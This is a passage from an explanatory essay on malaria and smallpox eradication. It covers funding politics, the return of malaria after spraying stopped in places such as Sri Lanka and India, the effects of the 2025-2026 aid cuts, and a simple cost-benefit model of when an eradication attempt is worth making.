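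| 1966 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 13.2 |
| 1970 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 10.8 |

WHO even had more malaria posts in 1963 than in 1962. The loss of funding probably hurt other health work first, since WHO had intended the replacement money for other purposes. It also left the campaign with a flat budget while the attack and consolidation phases were lasting much longer than planned.

Governments and donors spent an estimated $1,400 million on malaria eradication between 1957 and 1967, and only about a tenth of it passed through WHO. The rest came from the affected countries and from direct aid, much of it American. A country's campaign therefore depended mostly on whether its own government and the United States were willing to keep paying.

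### The Cold War

American support had political motives as well as medical ones. Paul Russell, a malariologist from the Rockefeller Foundation, defended the proposal at the 1955 Assembly, arguing that malaria left people more open to "political germs that can delay and destroy freedom". In the history that Malagón reviews, Marcos Cueto argues that the United States backed the campaign mainly to increase its presence in Latin America and other malarious regions and to resist communism, though it also saw a business opportunity.

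The Soviet Union was not taking part in WHO's work when the Assembly adopted malaria eradication. It returned in 1957 and proposed smallpox eradication the next year, offering 25 million doses of vaccine. At the Assembly in Minneapolis, Viktor Zhdanov opened his report with a letter from Thomas Jefferson to Edward Jenner. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, show that Soviet officials had prepared carefully and had shared a first draft with supporters at WHO headquarters in March 1958.

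These motives help explain why both programmes won support, and why malaria eradication attracted so much money before anyone had shown it could work in the hardest places. They do not explain why spraying failed there.

### The return to control in 1969

By 1966 donors and governments were losing confidence. The Expert Committee examined 42 national programmes and found satisfactory progress in only 12. In another 22, progress was slow, and the countries had corrected their problems late or inadequately. In the remaining 8, corrective measures had not worked or nobody had taken any.

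In the review that the Assembly had requested in 1969, WHO's Director-General concluded that existing methods were still laborious and often too expensive for developing countries, and that eradication would stay out of reach for many years without simpler ones. The epidemic in Sri Lanka had just strengthened the case for change.

The Assembly accepted control where eradication was not yet feasible, but it kept eradication as the final goal, and WHO kept the name of its Division of Malaria Eradication. The main donors, UNICEF and the American aid agency, had signed up for an effort with an end date, and they phased out their support between 1970 and 1973. The campaign's leaders had raised far more money than earlier control programmes had by promising to finish, but that promise also gave donors a reason to leave when the date passed.

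### A small office in Geneva

Smallpox eradication began with very little money. In 1959 WHO estimated that vaccinating everyone in the endemic areas would cost about $98 million, but it budgeted only about $190,000 for smallpox in 1960. Nobody at the World Health Assembly mentioned the gap. Until 1966, WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working on the disease.

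The Intensified Programme of 1967 had $2.4 million a year from WHO's regular budget. Its Geneva office consisted of four medical officers, two other officers and four secretaries, who tried to answer every request from the field within 48 hours. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980* reports that most of the professional staff eventually spent 50 to 70 percent of their time travelling. At times they coordinated as many as 150,000 workers, nearly all of them employed by national governments. WHO could not give those governments orders, so when officials did nothing, its staff sometimes appealed directly to the head of state.

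WHO's smallpox programme was always short of cash. Donations to it from 1967 to 1973 totalled $79,500. UNICEF, which had supported the malaria campaign generously, refused to contribute to another eradication programme. Much of the help came in other forms. The Soviet Union and other countries gave vaccine, and the United States paid most of the costs in West and Central Africa. American rules did not allow it to cover petrol, vehicle repairs or the teams' daily allowances, so WHO paid for those from its small budget. Large contributions began only in 1974, with Sweden's.

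The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated throughout. Soviet doctors worked in the Geneva office under Henderson, an American, and the office sent samples from suspected patients alternately to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow. The historian Erez Manela attributes the programme's success to American money and expertise combined with Soviet capacity to make vaccine.

### What the smallpox staff did differently

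Henderson wrote in 1998 that the lessons of malaria eradication were central to the smallpox strategy. He named three lessons, which concerned the malaria campaign's separate service, its rigid manual and its suspension of research.

Smallpox programmes worked inside the existing health services, partly because WHO could not have paid for separate ones and governments would not have accepted them. This turned out well because most countries had more health workers than they were using. The programme still had its own budget and full-time specialists, whom *Lessons and Benefits* calls essential, so it differed less from the malaria model than it might seem. Health officials who disliked the malaria services were often hostile to smallpox eradication too.

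WHO gave national staff a handbook that it deliberately called a draft, and in the foreword it encouraged them to change the methods. Programmes came to differ widely. In Ethiopia, which had few roads, teams relied on local volunteers and helicopters, while India organised huge searches on foot.

The staff could allow this variety because they judged every programme by whether smallpox disappeared. Before 1967 countries had mostly reported how many vaccinations they gave. Some claimed to vaccinate at least half their population every year while smallpox remained common, and nobody investigated why. Under the new system, assessors checked whether at least 80 percent of people had a vaccination scar and whether at least 95 percent of first vaccinations had worked. From 1974 teams also aimed to find three-quarters of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and to start containment within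 48 hours of discovery. Towards the end the staff added so many indicators that they could not analyse all the data, and found a few closely watched figures more useful.

WHO also arranged independent tests of the smallpox vaccine. Many manufacturers had been the only ones testing their own product, and even established laboratories in rich countries sometimes sent batches that were too weak. Some laboratory directors in endemic countries refused to submit samples, and a few countries went on using substandard vaccine.

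Research continued throughout the smallpox programme, although senior WHO officials insisted that staff already had the tools they needed. Field studies found that vaccination protected people for much longer than the textbooks stated, so teams could spend less time revaccinating and more time reaching unprotected people. Researchers also tested new vaccination instruments and were finishing a replacement vaccine when the last cases occurred. *Principles and lessons from the smallpox eradication programme* (Henderson, 1987) counts research among the main lessons, together with measurable goals, quality control and good staff. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* (Breman, de Quadros and colleagues, 2011) advises any future malaria campaign to start research early and keep it going.

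### What the official history leaves out

Much of this account comes from people who ran the programme. Henderson and his successor Isao Arita helped write WHO's official history, as did Frank Fenner, who chaired the commission that certified eradication. They had an incentive to believe that their own decisions mattered.

Bhattacharya and Campani argue that the official history uses WHO's archives selectively and concentrates on headquarters and on the years 1967 to 1977. They make a similar complaint about accounts from the American CDC, in which a few visionaries discover the right method in Africa and teach it to everyone else. They say both versions understate the work of national staff and earlier vaccination in Asia and Latin America.

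Participants disagree about the years before 1967. Arita called the work then a preparatory phase and remembered active programmes in countries such as Mali and Burma. Henderson thought the worldwide effort struggled until the United States stepped in. They also differed over Marcolino Candau, WHO's Director-General at the time. Henderson described him as an opponent of smallpox eradication, but Arita recalled him defending it before WHO's Executive Board in 1966.

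The number of countries with endemic smallpox fell from 59 in 1959 to 31 in 1967, before the Geneva office could have had much effect, which supports Arita's view of the early years. Governments also had their own reasons to act. The historian Gilberto Hochman found that the military rulers who took power in Brazil in 1964 saw a smallpox campaign as a way to gain international recognition. Bhattacharya's research shows that India's central and state governments kept firm control of the work there.

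The critics are less convincing when they call the official history largely a story of ideas imposed from above. The history says repeatedly that countries designed their own programmes and that important changes came from the field. The stronger objection is about who it credits, and for which years.

### Vaccination by force

The official history also contains too little about coercion. The historian Paul Greenough has documented both coercion and widespread resistance to it in South Asia. In the last years of the campaign, some teams entered houses at night and held people down to vaccinate them.

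The goal of eradication created pressure to do this. Officials who only want to control a disease can usually tolerate some refusals. A team trying to end the last outbreaks could not easily ignore an unvaccinated person in a patient's household, who might start the next one. The United States made the opposite choice in a mosquito eradication programme that ended in 1968 after costing $54 million. The programme failed largely because breeding sites were more numerous than expected and inspectors had no legal right to enter every property to look for them.

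In India, the programme also used methods other than force. It paid small sums to beggar families with smallpox so that they would stay in isolation. Rewards and help from village leaders persuaded many other people to cooperate. No one knows whether these methods would have been enough everywhere. Force may have ended some outbreaks sooner, but it also gave people a reason to hide from vaccinators.

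### Would better management have saved malaria eradication?

Smallpox was a much easier target than malaria. Its favourable features included a visible rash, lasting immunity and a heat-stable vaccine, and *Lessons and Benefits* describes the combination as unique among human infections. Many countries had already eliminated the disease before WHO adopted the global goal. Even so, Henderson thought that eradication succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins", so good management still mattered.

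Better management would have helped against malaria. A campaign that kept experienced malariologists, continued research and listened to people like Downs could have found its problem areas years earlier, and might also have had other insecticides and drugs ready.

Staff could not always fix the problem areas they found. In Mexico, they eventually tried drugs, treatment of breeding sites and insecticide in the places where mosquitoes rested outdoors, but Malagón reports that transmission continued at a low level. Many workers had already lost heart, so this was not a fair test of flexible management. After Mexico gave up eradication, it used much the same tools for control, and by 2008 it officially reported only one to three thousand cases a year. Other conditions had also changed by then, but the figures suggest that patient work could greatly reduce cases without ending transmission.

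Some obstacles were outside any malaria service's control. Cueto found that Mexico's problem areas were also its poorest. Nursing Clio's *Making Malaria History* describes research by the historian Randall Packard on Swaziland, where colonial laws and changes in farming and labour turned seasonal malaria into repeated epidemics between 1912 and 1945. The essay blames the campaign's failure partly on its neglect of such causes. That criticism is fair, but social reform would have taken much longer than the few years the planners had promised.

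Africa provides the strongest evidence that better management would not have been enough to eradicate malaria. At Garki, well-supervised teams with more money than any ordinary programme could not stop transmission. Henderson argues that large trials in the most difficult areas should have come before the campaign, and that WHO would never have launched the campaign if it had seen the results. Better managers could probably have freed more countries of malaria and protected more of the gains, but nobody had a method that worked in the African savanna, and worldwide eradication required one.

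## What happened to malaria when spraying stopped

Spraying houses with DDT helped reduce malaria in Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The government then stopped spraying, as WHO's plan required, and in 1969 the country recorded 537,700 cases.

### Sri Lanka comes close to elimination

*Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* reports 20 malaria epidemics in Sri Lanka between 1868 and 1948. The epidemic of 1934–1935 killed 80,000 people in seven months, according to Cousins in *Sri Lankans vigilant after bidding farewell to malaria* (2017).

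Sri Lanka organised DDT spraying in 1945, before any other country in the region. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* reports 91,990 cases in 1953. The authorities reduced spraying in 1954 because malaria had declined so much, but cases began to rise and the sprayers soon returned.

Sri Lanka began its eradication programme in 1958. According to *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*, it skipped the preparatory phase because it already had the necessary services and malaria was fairly well controlled. Teams sprayed every house in the dry zone and watched for new cases in the wetter zones, where they had found no sign of transmission. The law required doctors to report malaria promptly, and health workers tested more people's blood than WHO recommended. Seventeen people had malaria in 1963, and 11 of them had caught it abroad.

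### Four years of warnings

In 1964 Sri Lanka moved into the consolidation phase and stopped spraying. It recorded 150 cases that year, according to *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012), a systematic review of places where malaria came back. That was nearly nine times the 17 cases recorded in 1963. WHO's strictest limit for ending spraying was 0.1 cases per 1,000 people in malarious areas, which would have allowed 500 cases even if only five million people lived in such areas. The rise since 1963 was therefore a reason to worry, even though the total was well within the limit.

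Over the next three years, clusters of *P. falciparum* and *P. malariae* infections reappeared in growing numbers. Nájera and his co-authors write that the surveillance system did not react to four years of clear deterioration and made no use of 30 years of knowledge about how regularly epidemics struck the island.

Between July and September 1967 the country recorded 800 cases, mostly of *P. vivax*. *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* reports that many occurred in new farming settlements and development projects, probably because people there had been carrying the parasite unnoticed. The infection reached a gem-mining centre and the religious centre of Kataragama, where many people gathered, and spread from there to the rest of the malarious area.

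Estimates of how many people fell ill in the epidemic range from 500,000 to 1.5 million. Historians date it to 1967–1968 or 1968–1969, and recorded cases were still above half a million in 1969. Only 58 deaths were reported, probably because *P. vivax* kills far less often than *P. falciparum*.

| Year | Recorded cases | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 2.8 million | DDT spraying expands |
| 1953 | 91,990 | Spraying reduced the next year, then restored |
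| 1963 | 17 | Last year of general spraying |
| 1964 | 150 | Spraying stops |
| 1967 (July–September) | 800 | *P. vivax* spreads from new settlements |
| 1969 | 537,700 | Epidemic |
| 1975 | 400,700 | Epidemic |
| 1987 | 680,000 | Epidemic |
| 1991–1992 | 400,000 | Epidemic |
| 1999 | 290,000 | Epidemic, followed by a steady decline |
| 2012 | | Last locally acquired case, in October |
| 2016 | | WHO certifies the country as malaria-free |

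The authorities ended general spraying because the eradication plan told them to and, according to *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria*, to keep mosquitoes from becoming resistant to DDT. Several histories blame complacency, and once malaria seemed to be over, the authorities did disband many spray teams and money became scarcer. But letting surveillance weaken at the same time was a worse mistake than ending general spraying, because after 1964 the country had little else to protect it.

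When the spray teams returned, many mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT. Resistance made recovery harder, but it can't explain an epidemic that began after general spraying had ended. Renewed control reduced malaria after 1969, though further epidemics followed every decade or so. *Technical and operational underpinnings of malaria elimination from Sri Lanka* dates the final decline from 1999, during the country's civil war. Sri Lanka had only six local cases in 1963, but it took another 49 years to eliminate the disease.

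### India's return to millions of cases

India had an estimated 100 million malaria cases a year in the early twentieth century and about 100,000 in 1965. By 1976 the number had risen to 6 million. The United States had been supplying DDT, and when that commitment ended, India could neither buy nor make enough. In 1965–1966 its DDT supply was more than 30 percent short.

DDT resistance was widespread in India too, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the insecticide still partly worked and that alternatives were available. The oil crisis of the 1970s later made insecticides more expensive. Nájera and colleagues write that shrinking budgets and a strong La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific that alters rainfall elsewhere, led to severe epidemics in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey in the mid-1970s.

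India kept most of its gains. Six million cases were 60 times the number in 1965, but only 6 percent of the early estimate.

### Why malaria returns

Spraying shortens mosquitoes' lives while the insecticide lasts. It does not change the climate, the places where mosquitoes breed or the houses where they bite people, so it leaves R0 as it was. In Yaoundé, the capital of Cameroon, a pilot project began spraying in 1954 and achieved excellent results. After it ended in 1960, the mosquitoes recovered completely and malaria increased.

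For malaria to return, the parasite must also be reintroduced, unless some people still carry it. Nearly a million migrants moved into the Brazilian Amazon in the 1970s to farm or look for gold, and some may have brought infections from Bolivia. Sugar plantations in Swaziland hired workers from Mozambique, where malaria was common, and settled them in an area well suited to mosquitoes. Mosquitoes that flew across the demilitarised zone from North Korea seem to have brought malaria back to South Korea, which had eliminated it.

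How fast malaria spreads after spraying stops depends partly on immunity. Suppose that R0 in a district is 5 and that malaria has been common there for generations. The number of infections stays roughly level, with each leading to about one more rather than five, because many infectious bites fall on people who are already infected or partly immune. After ten years of successful spraying, hardly anyone is infected and much of the immunity has faded. If spraying then stops, each infection can lead to nearly five others, and a single traveller's infection could lead to about 3,000 new ones in the fifth round of transmission.

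Loss of immunity can also make malaria more dangerous, because adults as well as young children may become seriously ill. The critics of 1955 were right that immunity would fade, but there is much less evidence that people ended up worse off than if nobody had sprayed. Cohen and his co-authors distinguish a resurgence, in which malaria returns towards its old level, from a "rebound" above that level, which they call hypothetical. In Garki, the share of people infected rose from below 5 percent back to about 50 percent after the project ended, and it exceeded the share in untreated villages only briefly. Sri Lanka recorded about a fifth as many cases in 1969 as in 1946.

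Health workers can stop a returning infection if they find it early, but they tend to stop looking when malaria becomes rare. Once WHO had certified Mauritius as malaria-free, the country ended regular testing and reduced mosquito control. Malaria returned after a natural disaster in 1975. In the highlands of Madagascar, a campaign had confined malaria to a few small areas by 1960. By 1979 the authorities had closed even the centres that gave out malaria drugs. Cases then rose rapidly until DDT spraying resumed.

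### Seventy-five resurgences

Cohen and colleagues searched scientific databases and WHO's collections for articles on malaria resurgences published up to August 2011. They counted a resurgence only if malaria rose for more than one year or season in a place where control measures had previously reduced it. From 927 records, they found 208 reports of 75 resurgences in 61 countries, the earliest in Spain in 1936.

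Two reviewers then noted every cause that the reports suggested, and Baird's figures on resistance and weakened programmes match their count. Most resurgences had more than one cause:

| Suggested cause | Resurgences |
|---|---|
| Weakened control programme, for any reason | 68 (91%) |
| Lack of money | 37 or 39 (the article gives both figures) |
| Complacency or poor work | 32 |
| War or disaster that disrupted the programme | 17 |
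| Deliberate end to the measures | 17 |
| Conditions more favourable to transmission, such as migration or new irrigation | 44 (59%) |
| Resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 (32%) |

In the highlands of western Kenya, three rounds of spraying with WHO's support reduced the share of people infected to between 0.5 and 2 percent. When the local government had to take over the cost in 1957, it found that this equalled the district's entire health budget and ended the programme. By 1959 malaria had increased sharply. Zanzibar reduced the share of people infected from 76 percent in 1957 to below 5 percent in 1967. Its president, Abeid Karume, then stopped the spraying because he believed that Africans were "malaria-proof". By 1973 the share on the main island had risen to 54 percent.

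Some donors withdrew because malaria control had succeeded. In 1969 only 1.7 percent of blood slides in Thailand contained parasites, and foreign governments phased out their aid the next year. Within six years the share had risen to 8 percent. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood vaccination, which many countries keep funding even though parents rarely see measles or diphtheria. They want governments to budget for malaria in the same way, regardless of the current number of cases.

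These figures count the causes people suggested, and the evidence behind them is thin. Of 273 suggested causes, only 45 came with a detailed argument or analysis. Of those 45, 27 were weakened programmes, 15 were more favourable conditions and 3 were technical problems such as resistance. Baird's later statement that 24 resurgences "resulted directly" from resistance is therefore stronger than the review supports. Staff of national programmes may also have been reluctant to blame their own work, which would make the review understate the role of weakened programmes.

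The review is less useful for predicting what happens when a programme is cut, because it covers only places where malaria came back and would leave out any programme that weakened without a resurgence.

Resistance and lack of money often made each other worse. DDT was among the cheapest insecticides, so a country whose mosquitoes became resistant to it had to pay more for the same protection. Nicaragua faced resistance to DDT and dieldrin in 1960, when it was already short of money, and malaria returned to its original level. In Indonesia, by contrast, a more intensive programme greatly reduced malaria after a resurgence, even though mosquitoes and parasites had become resistant.

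Sixteen of the 75 resurgences, including those in Sri Lanka and India, began between 1956 and 1968, while the eradication campaign was still running. People often date the resurgences from 1969, when WHO abandoned eradication, and News Ghana's *Africa Expands Malaria Vaccines as US Funding Cuts Threaten Progress* quotes Daniel Ngamije, who directs WHO's malaria programme, as saying that this decision triggered a resurgence. The loss of donors after 1969 certainly hurt many programmes.

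### Where elimination lasted

Fifty programmes had eliminated malaria, most of them during the eradication campaign. The review found later resurgences in only four: Armenia, Mauritius, South Korea and republics of the former Soviet Union. This record looks much better than that of countries that only reduced malaria, but it excludes Sri Lanka and India because they never eliminated the disease.

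The countries that eliminated malaria also had an easier task, since most began with good control programmes and relatively little malaria. Their health services could find and treat an imported case before many mosquitoes had bitten the patient. Jamaica had an outbreak 44 years after eliminating malaria, and Trinidad had one of 22 cases in 1994–1995, but neither led to a lasting resurgence.

In some countries, malaria probably could no longer spread for long even without special measures. Screened houses keep mosquitoes out, drainage removes breeding places, and prompt treatment shortens the time a patient can infect others. If these changes lower the average number of new infections per case to 0.8, an imported case leads to four more on average before transmission dies out. If the number is still 3, health workers have to prevent more than two-thirds of the infections each case would cause,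 and keep doing so for as long as travellers bring in the parasite.

Countries did not strictly need wealth or a favourable climate to stay free of malaria. Taiwan depended on donors and had the potential for heavy transmission, yet malaria has not returned there. Cohen and colleagues also found that countries attempting elimination around 2010 had nearly the same average income per person as the successful countries had in the 1960s. Neither comparison shows that the savanna countries of Africa could have done the same, since the potential for transmission was much greater there.

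### From neglect to nets

After 1969 WHO's official alternative to eradication was control, but in many countries control was not well funded for about 30 years. Donors moved their money to general health programmes. Experienced staff left because years of routine spraying had offered them little professional interest. Unions made it hard to cut the number of sprayers, and programmes kept working in the areas that were already best protected, so much of the remaining money went where there was least malaria. Meanwhile, chloroquine was becoming less effective across Africa.

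Funding grew again after 2000. Much of it came through the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools donations from governments, and through an American programme, the President's Malaria Initiative. The main new tool was a bed net treated with insecticide, which keeps mosquitoes off the sleeper and kills many that land on the net. Health services have since distributed more than 3 billion of them. They also replaced chloroquine with artemisinin combinations, in which artemisinin rapidly kills most of the parasites and a longer-lasting partner drug removes the rest. Spraying continued in some areas.

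WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025), which gives estimates up to 2024, shows a large improvement before 2015 and little since:

| | 2000 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per 1,000 people at risk, worldwide | 79.4 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people at risk, worldwide | 28.6 | 14.9 | 13.8 |
| Cases per 1,000 people at risk, WHO's African Region | 354.1 | 243.2 | 237.6 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people at risk, WHO's African Region | 140.1 | 62.5 | 51.9 |

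About 580,000 people in WHO's African Region died of malaria in 2024. At the 2000 death rate, nearly 1.6 million would have died. That difference makes up almost all of the million malaria deaths that WHO estimates the world avoided in 2024. WHO estimates that the world has avoided 14 million deaths and 2.3 billion cases since 2000.

WHO announced the figure for 2024 under the headline *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), which gives the new tools too much credit. Older nets and drugs also contributed, as did urbanisation, better housing and better nutrition, as the full report acknowledges. The report also credits nets with a 70 percent reduction in African malaria cases between 2000 and 2015, but by its own estimates cases per person at risk fell by only 31 percent. Perhaps it means that nets account for 70 percent of the cases avoided. Even if general development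 deserves much of the credit, control has probably saved several million lives without eradicating the disease.

### The plateau since 2015

The world had an estimated 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, up from 230 million and 578,000 in 2015. Deaths rose only because the population grew, since the death rate fell slightly. Cases rose even per person at risk. WHO had aimed for 18 cases per 1,000 people by 2025, less than a third of the actual rate in 2024.

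One would expect a plateau if countries maintain a measure without extending it, as happened in the Garki villages with the most mosquitoes. Just under half of the people at risk in sub-Saharan Africa slept under a treated net in 2024, about the same share as in 2015. Spending on malaria reached $3.9 billion in 2024, while WHO's plan called for $9.3 billion by 2025.

Mosquitoes' resistance to insecticides has made existing measures less effective. Most bed nets contained pyrethroids, a single class of insecticide. Of the 53 countries that reported on pyrethroid resistance between 2020 and 2024, 48 confirmed it. Manufacturers responded with nets that contain a second insecticide or a chemical that blocks one of the mosquito's defences. These made up 10 percent of the nets shipped to sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 and 84 percent in 2024.

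Parasites that survive artemisinin for longer than usual have appeared independently in several parts of Africa. Researchers have confirmed this partial resistance in Eritrea, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, and in some places in Uganda more than half of the parasites carry mutations associated with it. Artemisinin is given with a partner drug that kills the parasites it leaves behind, so the combinations still cure most patients. But partial resistance leaves more parasites for the partner drugs to kill, and few good replacements exist if those drugs fail too.

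Some parasites have also become harder to detect. The most common rapid test detects a protein that *P. falciparum* makes, and researchers in 42 countries have found parasites that lack the gene for it. A patient infected with them can test negative and go home untreated. In six countries, including Ethiopia and Brazil, more than 15 percent of parasites lack the gene, so WHO recommends a different test there.

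Drug resistance does not always stop progress against malaria. Partial resistance to artemisinin was widespread in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam before it was a serious concern in Africa. Governments and donors responded with more money, closer surveillance and different drugs, and *P. falciparum* cases in the wider Mekong region fell by nearly 90 percent between 2015 and 2024. All three countries are now close to eliminating that species. But transmission there was much lower than in most of tropical Africa, so the same response might achieve less in Uganda.

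Malaria programmes also have two vaccines, RTS,S and R21, which no one had during the eradication campaign. By April 2026, 25 countries were introducing them, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026). In the areas of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi that first used RTS,S, deaths from all causes except injury fell by 13 percent among children old enough to receive it. That is a large effect for one vaccine, but children need four doses, and neither vaccine protects as well or for as long as the smallpox vaccine did. In 20 African countries, health workers also give young children antimalarial drugs every month during the malaria season. These health workers reached 54 million children per round in 2024, up from about 170,000 in 2012.

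These tools add protection but don't reduce the need for regular work. Nets wear out within a few years, the seasonal drugs protect a child for about a month, and every new generation needs vaccinating. People disagree about whether to aim for eradication again, but no country can safely stop these measures while the parasite can still spread there.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, including the President's Malaria Initiative. More than half of the 64 countries with malaria that WHO surveyed reported moderate or severe disruption. *African leaders and regional institutions* reports delays to 40 percent of planned bed-net campaigns, which were meant to reach 425 million people.

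Researchers had to estimate the consequences with models. The Malaria Atlas Project, which maps the disease, calculated that the American programme would have prevented 13.6 million cases and 104,000 deaths in Africa in 2025 if it had worked normally. In an internal memo, the American aid agency estimated that closing the programme permanently would cause 12.5 to 17.9 million more cases and 71,000 to 166,000 more deaths a year.

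Both estimates show the programme's value, but the actual harm in 2025 was probably smaller because some American funding resumed through the State Department. WHO also writes that quick action by governments and other donors kept most campaigns to distribute mosquito nets and seasonal malaria drugs on track.

The reductions have continued, though. Jaishree Raman, who runs a South African laboratory that monitors drug resistance, writes in allAfrica's *Climate Change and Funding Cuts Threaten Malaria Targets* (2026) that the Global Fund's grants to countries for 2026–2028 are on average 18 percent lower than before. That is close to the scenario in *Funding cuts threaten catastrophic malaria resurgence, study warns* (2025), in which a 20 percent cut in support for the Fund would lead to 33 million more cases and 82,000 more deaths by 2030. Raman adds that countries now prioritize protecting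 the people at highest risk over eliminating malaria.

Zimbabwe is the most worrying example so far. It recorded about 17,000 cases and 34 deaths between January and April 2024, and more than 65,000 cases and 174 deaths between January and mid-April 2026. Save the Children's *Aid cuts threaten Zimbabwe’s malaria gains, with cases and deaths surging* (2026) attributes the increase to the early closure of the country's largest malaria programme, which led to shortages of nets, late mosquito control and weaker surveillance.

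The charity helped to run that programme. Its comparison starts from an exceptionally good year, since Zimbabwe's cases had fallen by 77 percent between 2023 and 2024. Severe floods in early 2026 also gave mosquitoes more places to breed. Malaria rose at the same time in South Africa, which pays for nearly all of its own programme, so aid cuts are unlikely to explain the whole regional increase. The cuts could still have made Zimbabwe much less able to cope with the floods.

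Elsewhere, reported cases fell. Burkina Faso had 32 percent fewer in 2025 than in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Malawi recorded 1.8 million in the first half of 2026, down from 2.4 million a year earlier, and officials credit the nets they handed out in 2024 and 2025, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026). Cuts may take time to show in such countries because nets people already own keep working for a while.

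Malaria can also rise without a cut in aid. Rwanda reduced its annual cases from 4.8 million in 2016–2017 to 620,000 in 2023–2024, but *Investigating the resurgence of malaria in Rwanda* reports 802,428 for calendar year 2024, before the American aid freeze. The review lists possible reasons including resistance, climate, migration, and funding and organisational problems.

A recent case in Uganda gives clearer evidence of what happens when a control measure stops. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* reports that malaria returned rapidly there after a successful programme of spraying and nets ended, and came under control again once spraying resumed.

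Separating the effect of the aid cuts from the effects of weather and resistance will take several years of reliable figures, which some countries may not have. At least 21 countries have reduced or cancelled activities such as surveillance, according to allAfrica's *Why Stronger Surveillance Is the Key to the Future of Malaria Control*. A small rise in malaria in those countries, like Sri Lanka's in 1964, would be easier to miss.

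## Weighing the cost of finishing against the cost of continuing

Malaria control costs money every year, and the American aid cuts of 2025 left many countries with less to spend on it. Eradication would end most of that spending, but the attempt costs more while it lasts and may fail. The choice therefore depends on the chance of success as well as the costs.

### A rule for deciding

Suppose control costs c a year, and the illness and deaths that continue under control do harm worth d a year. Eradication would save c + d a year, minus the yearly cost g of guarding against the disease's return, for example by securing laboratory stocks. The saving is permanent, but people usually value money less the longer they have to wait for it. If they discount it at a yearly rate r, the saving is worth (c + d − g)/r today.

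The attempt costs K on top of what control would have cost, and its chance of success is p. If it fails, it causes a further loss L, such as a resurgence among people who have lost their immunity. The attempt is worth making if

p(c + d − g)/r > K + (1 − p)L

Let c + d be 10, g be 1, r be 5 percent, K be 90 and L be 30. Success is then worth 9/0.05, or 180. With an 80 percent chance of success, the expected benefit is 144 and the expected cost is 96, so the attempt gains 48 on average. With a 50 percent chance, it loses 15 on average. The expected benefit equals the expected cost when p is 120/210, so the attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above about 57 percent.

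That threshold moves a good deal when one of the numbers changes:

| Change to the example | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Failure causes no further loss (L = 0) | 50% |
| Failure is much worse (L = 100) | 68% |
| Guarding costs more (g = 4) | 80% |
| Discount rate of 3% | 36% |
| Discount rate of 8% | 84% |
| Discount rate of 10% | 100% |

The discount rate matters so much because the costs come early and most of the savings come late. A poor country with urgent needs has good reason to use a high rate. Miller and colleagues quote Larry Brilliant, who studied India's smallpox campaign, on why eradication did not strongly motivate the country's health planners. The planners faced emergencies, and the savings would come only years later.

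The rule also assumes that the savings begin at once. If they begin ten years later, they are worth only about 110 today, and the attempt needs an 85 percent chance of success. An overrun therefore weakens the case for a campaign in two ways, by raising K and by delaying the savings.

A large L is a reason not to begin a campaign, but once the campaign has brought the disease low, L becomes a reason to continue, since giving up would cause the same resurgence as failing. Suppose half of K has been spent. That money no longer counts, so the decision is whether to spend the remaining 45 for a chance of gaining 180 and avoiding a loss of 30. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 45/210, or about 21 percent.

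This reasoning is sound, but it can keep a failing campaign going. If success always seems to need just 20 more, each extension is worth making even when its chance of success is only about 10 percent. Ten extensions would cost 200, which is more than success is worth, and if each had a 10 percent chance, all ten would fail about one time in three.

Nobody knows p in advance. Campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed, and smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated. Rinderpest, a cattle disease, followed in 2011. One success in five for human diseases is far below 57 percent, but the diseases differ so much that this record is only a starting point for estimating p.

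### The least favourable place

A campaign can do well almost everywhere and still fail. Suppose it has ten difficult districts left, each with an independent 95 percent chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is only 60 percent. With twelve such districts it is 54 percent, which is too low to justify the attempt in the example above.

Economists call eradication a weakest-link problem, and polio is a clear case. Polio is a viral disease that can paralyse children, and WHO and its partners have been trying to eradicate it since 1988. In 2004 leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano claimed that the vaccine contained HIV and sterility drugs, and vaccination stopped across northern Nigeria for a long time. The virus spread to ten other African countries and as far as Indonesia. By then the campaign had spent more than $3 billion over 16 years, and vaccinators had to return to areas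 with more than 300 million people.

Kano's leaders distrusted the vaccine, but a government could also hold up eradication because it would lose money by finishing. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett combines epidemiology with game theory to work out when countries would eliminate a disease of their own accord. Sometimes each country gains enough to do so whatever its neighbours do, but sometimes elimination is worthwhile only if all the others have eliminated the disease too, so governments mainly need assurance that the others will finish. Eradication is much harder to achieve if the last country would lose by finishing, even though the world would gain.

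Imagine ten countries that each spend 1 a year on vaccination. At a discount rate of 5 percent, being able to stop is worth 20 to each of them, or 200 in total. Nine have eliminated the disease, and the tenth would have to spend 30 to do the same. That 30 would gain the world 200, but only 20 of it would go to the country that paid. Its incentive to eliminate the disease also shrinks as its neighbours succeed, because fewer infections reach it from abroad.

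The other nine countries could compensate the tenth for its loss and still be much better off. But each would prefer the others to pay, and WHO has no power to force any of them. Barrett concludes that coordination will not always be enough and that some eradication campaigns need much stronger international institutions.

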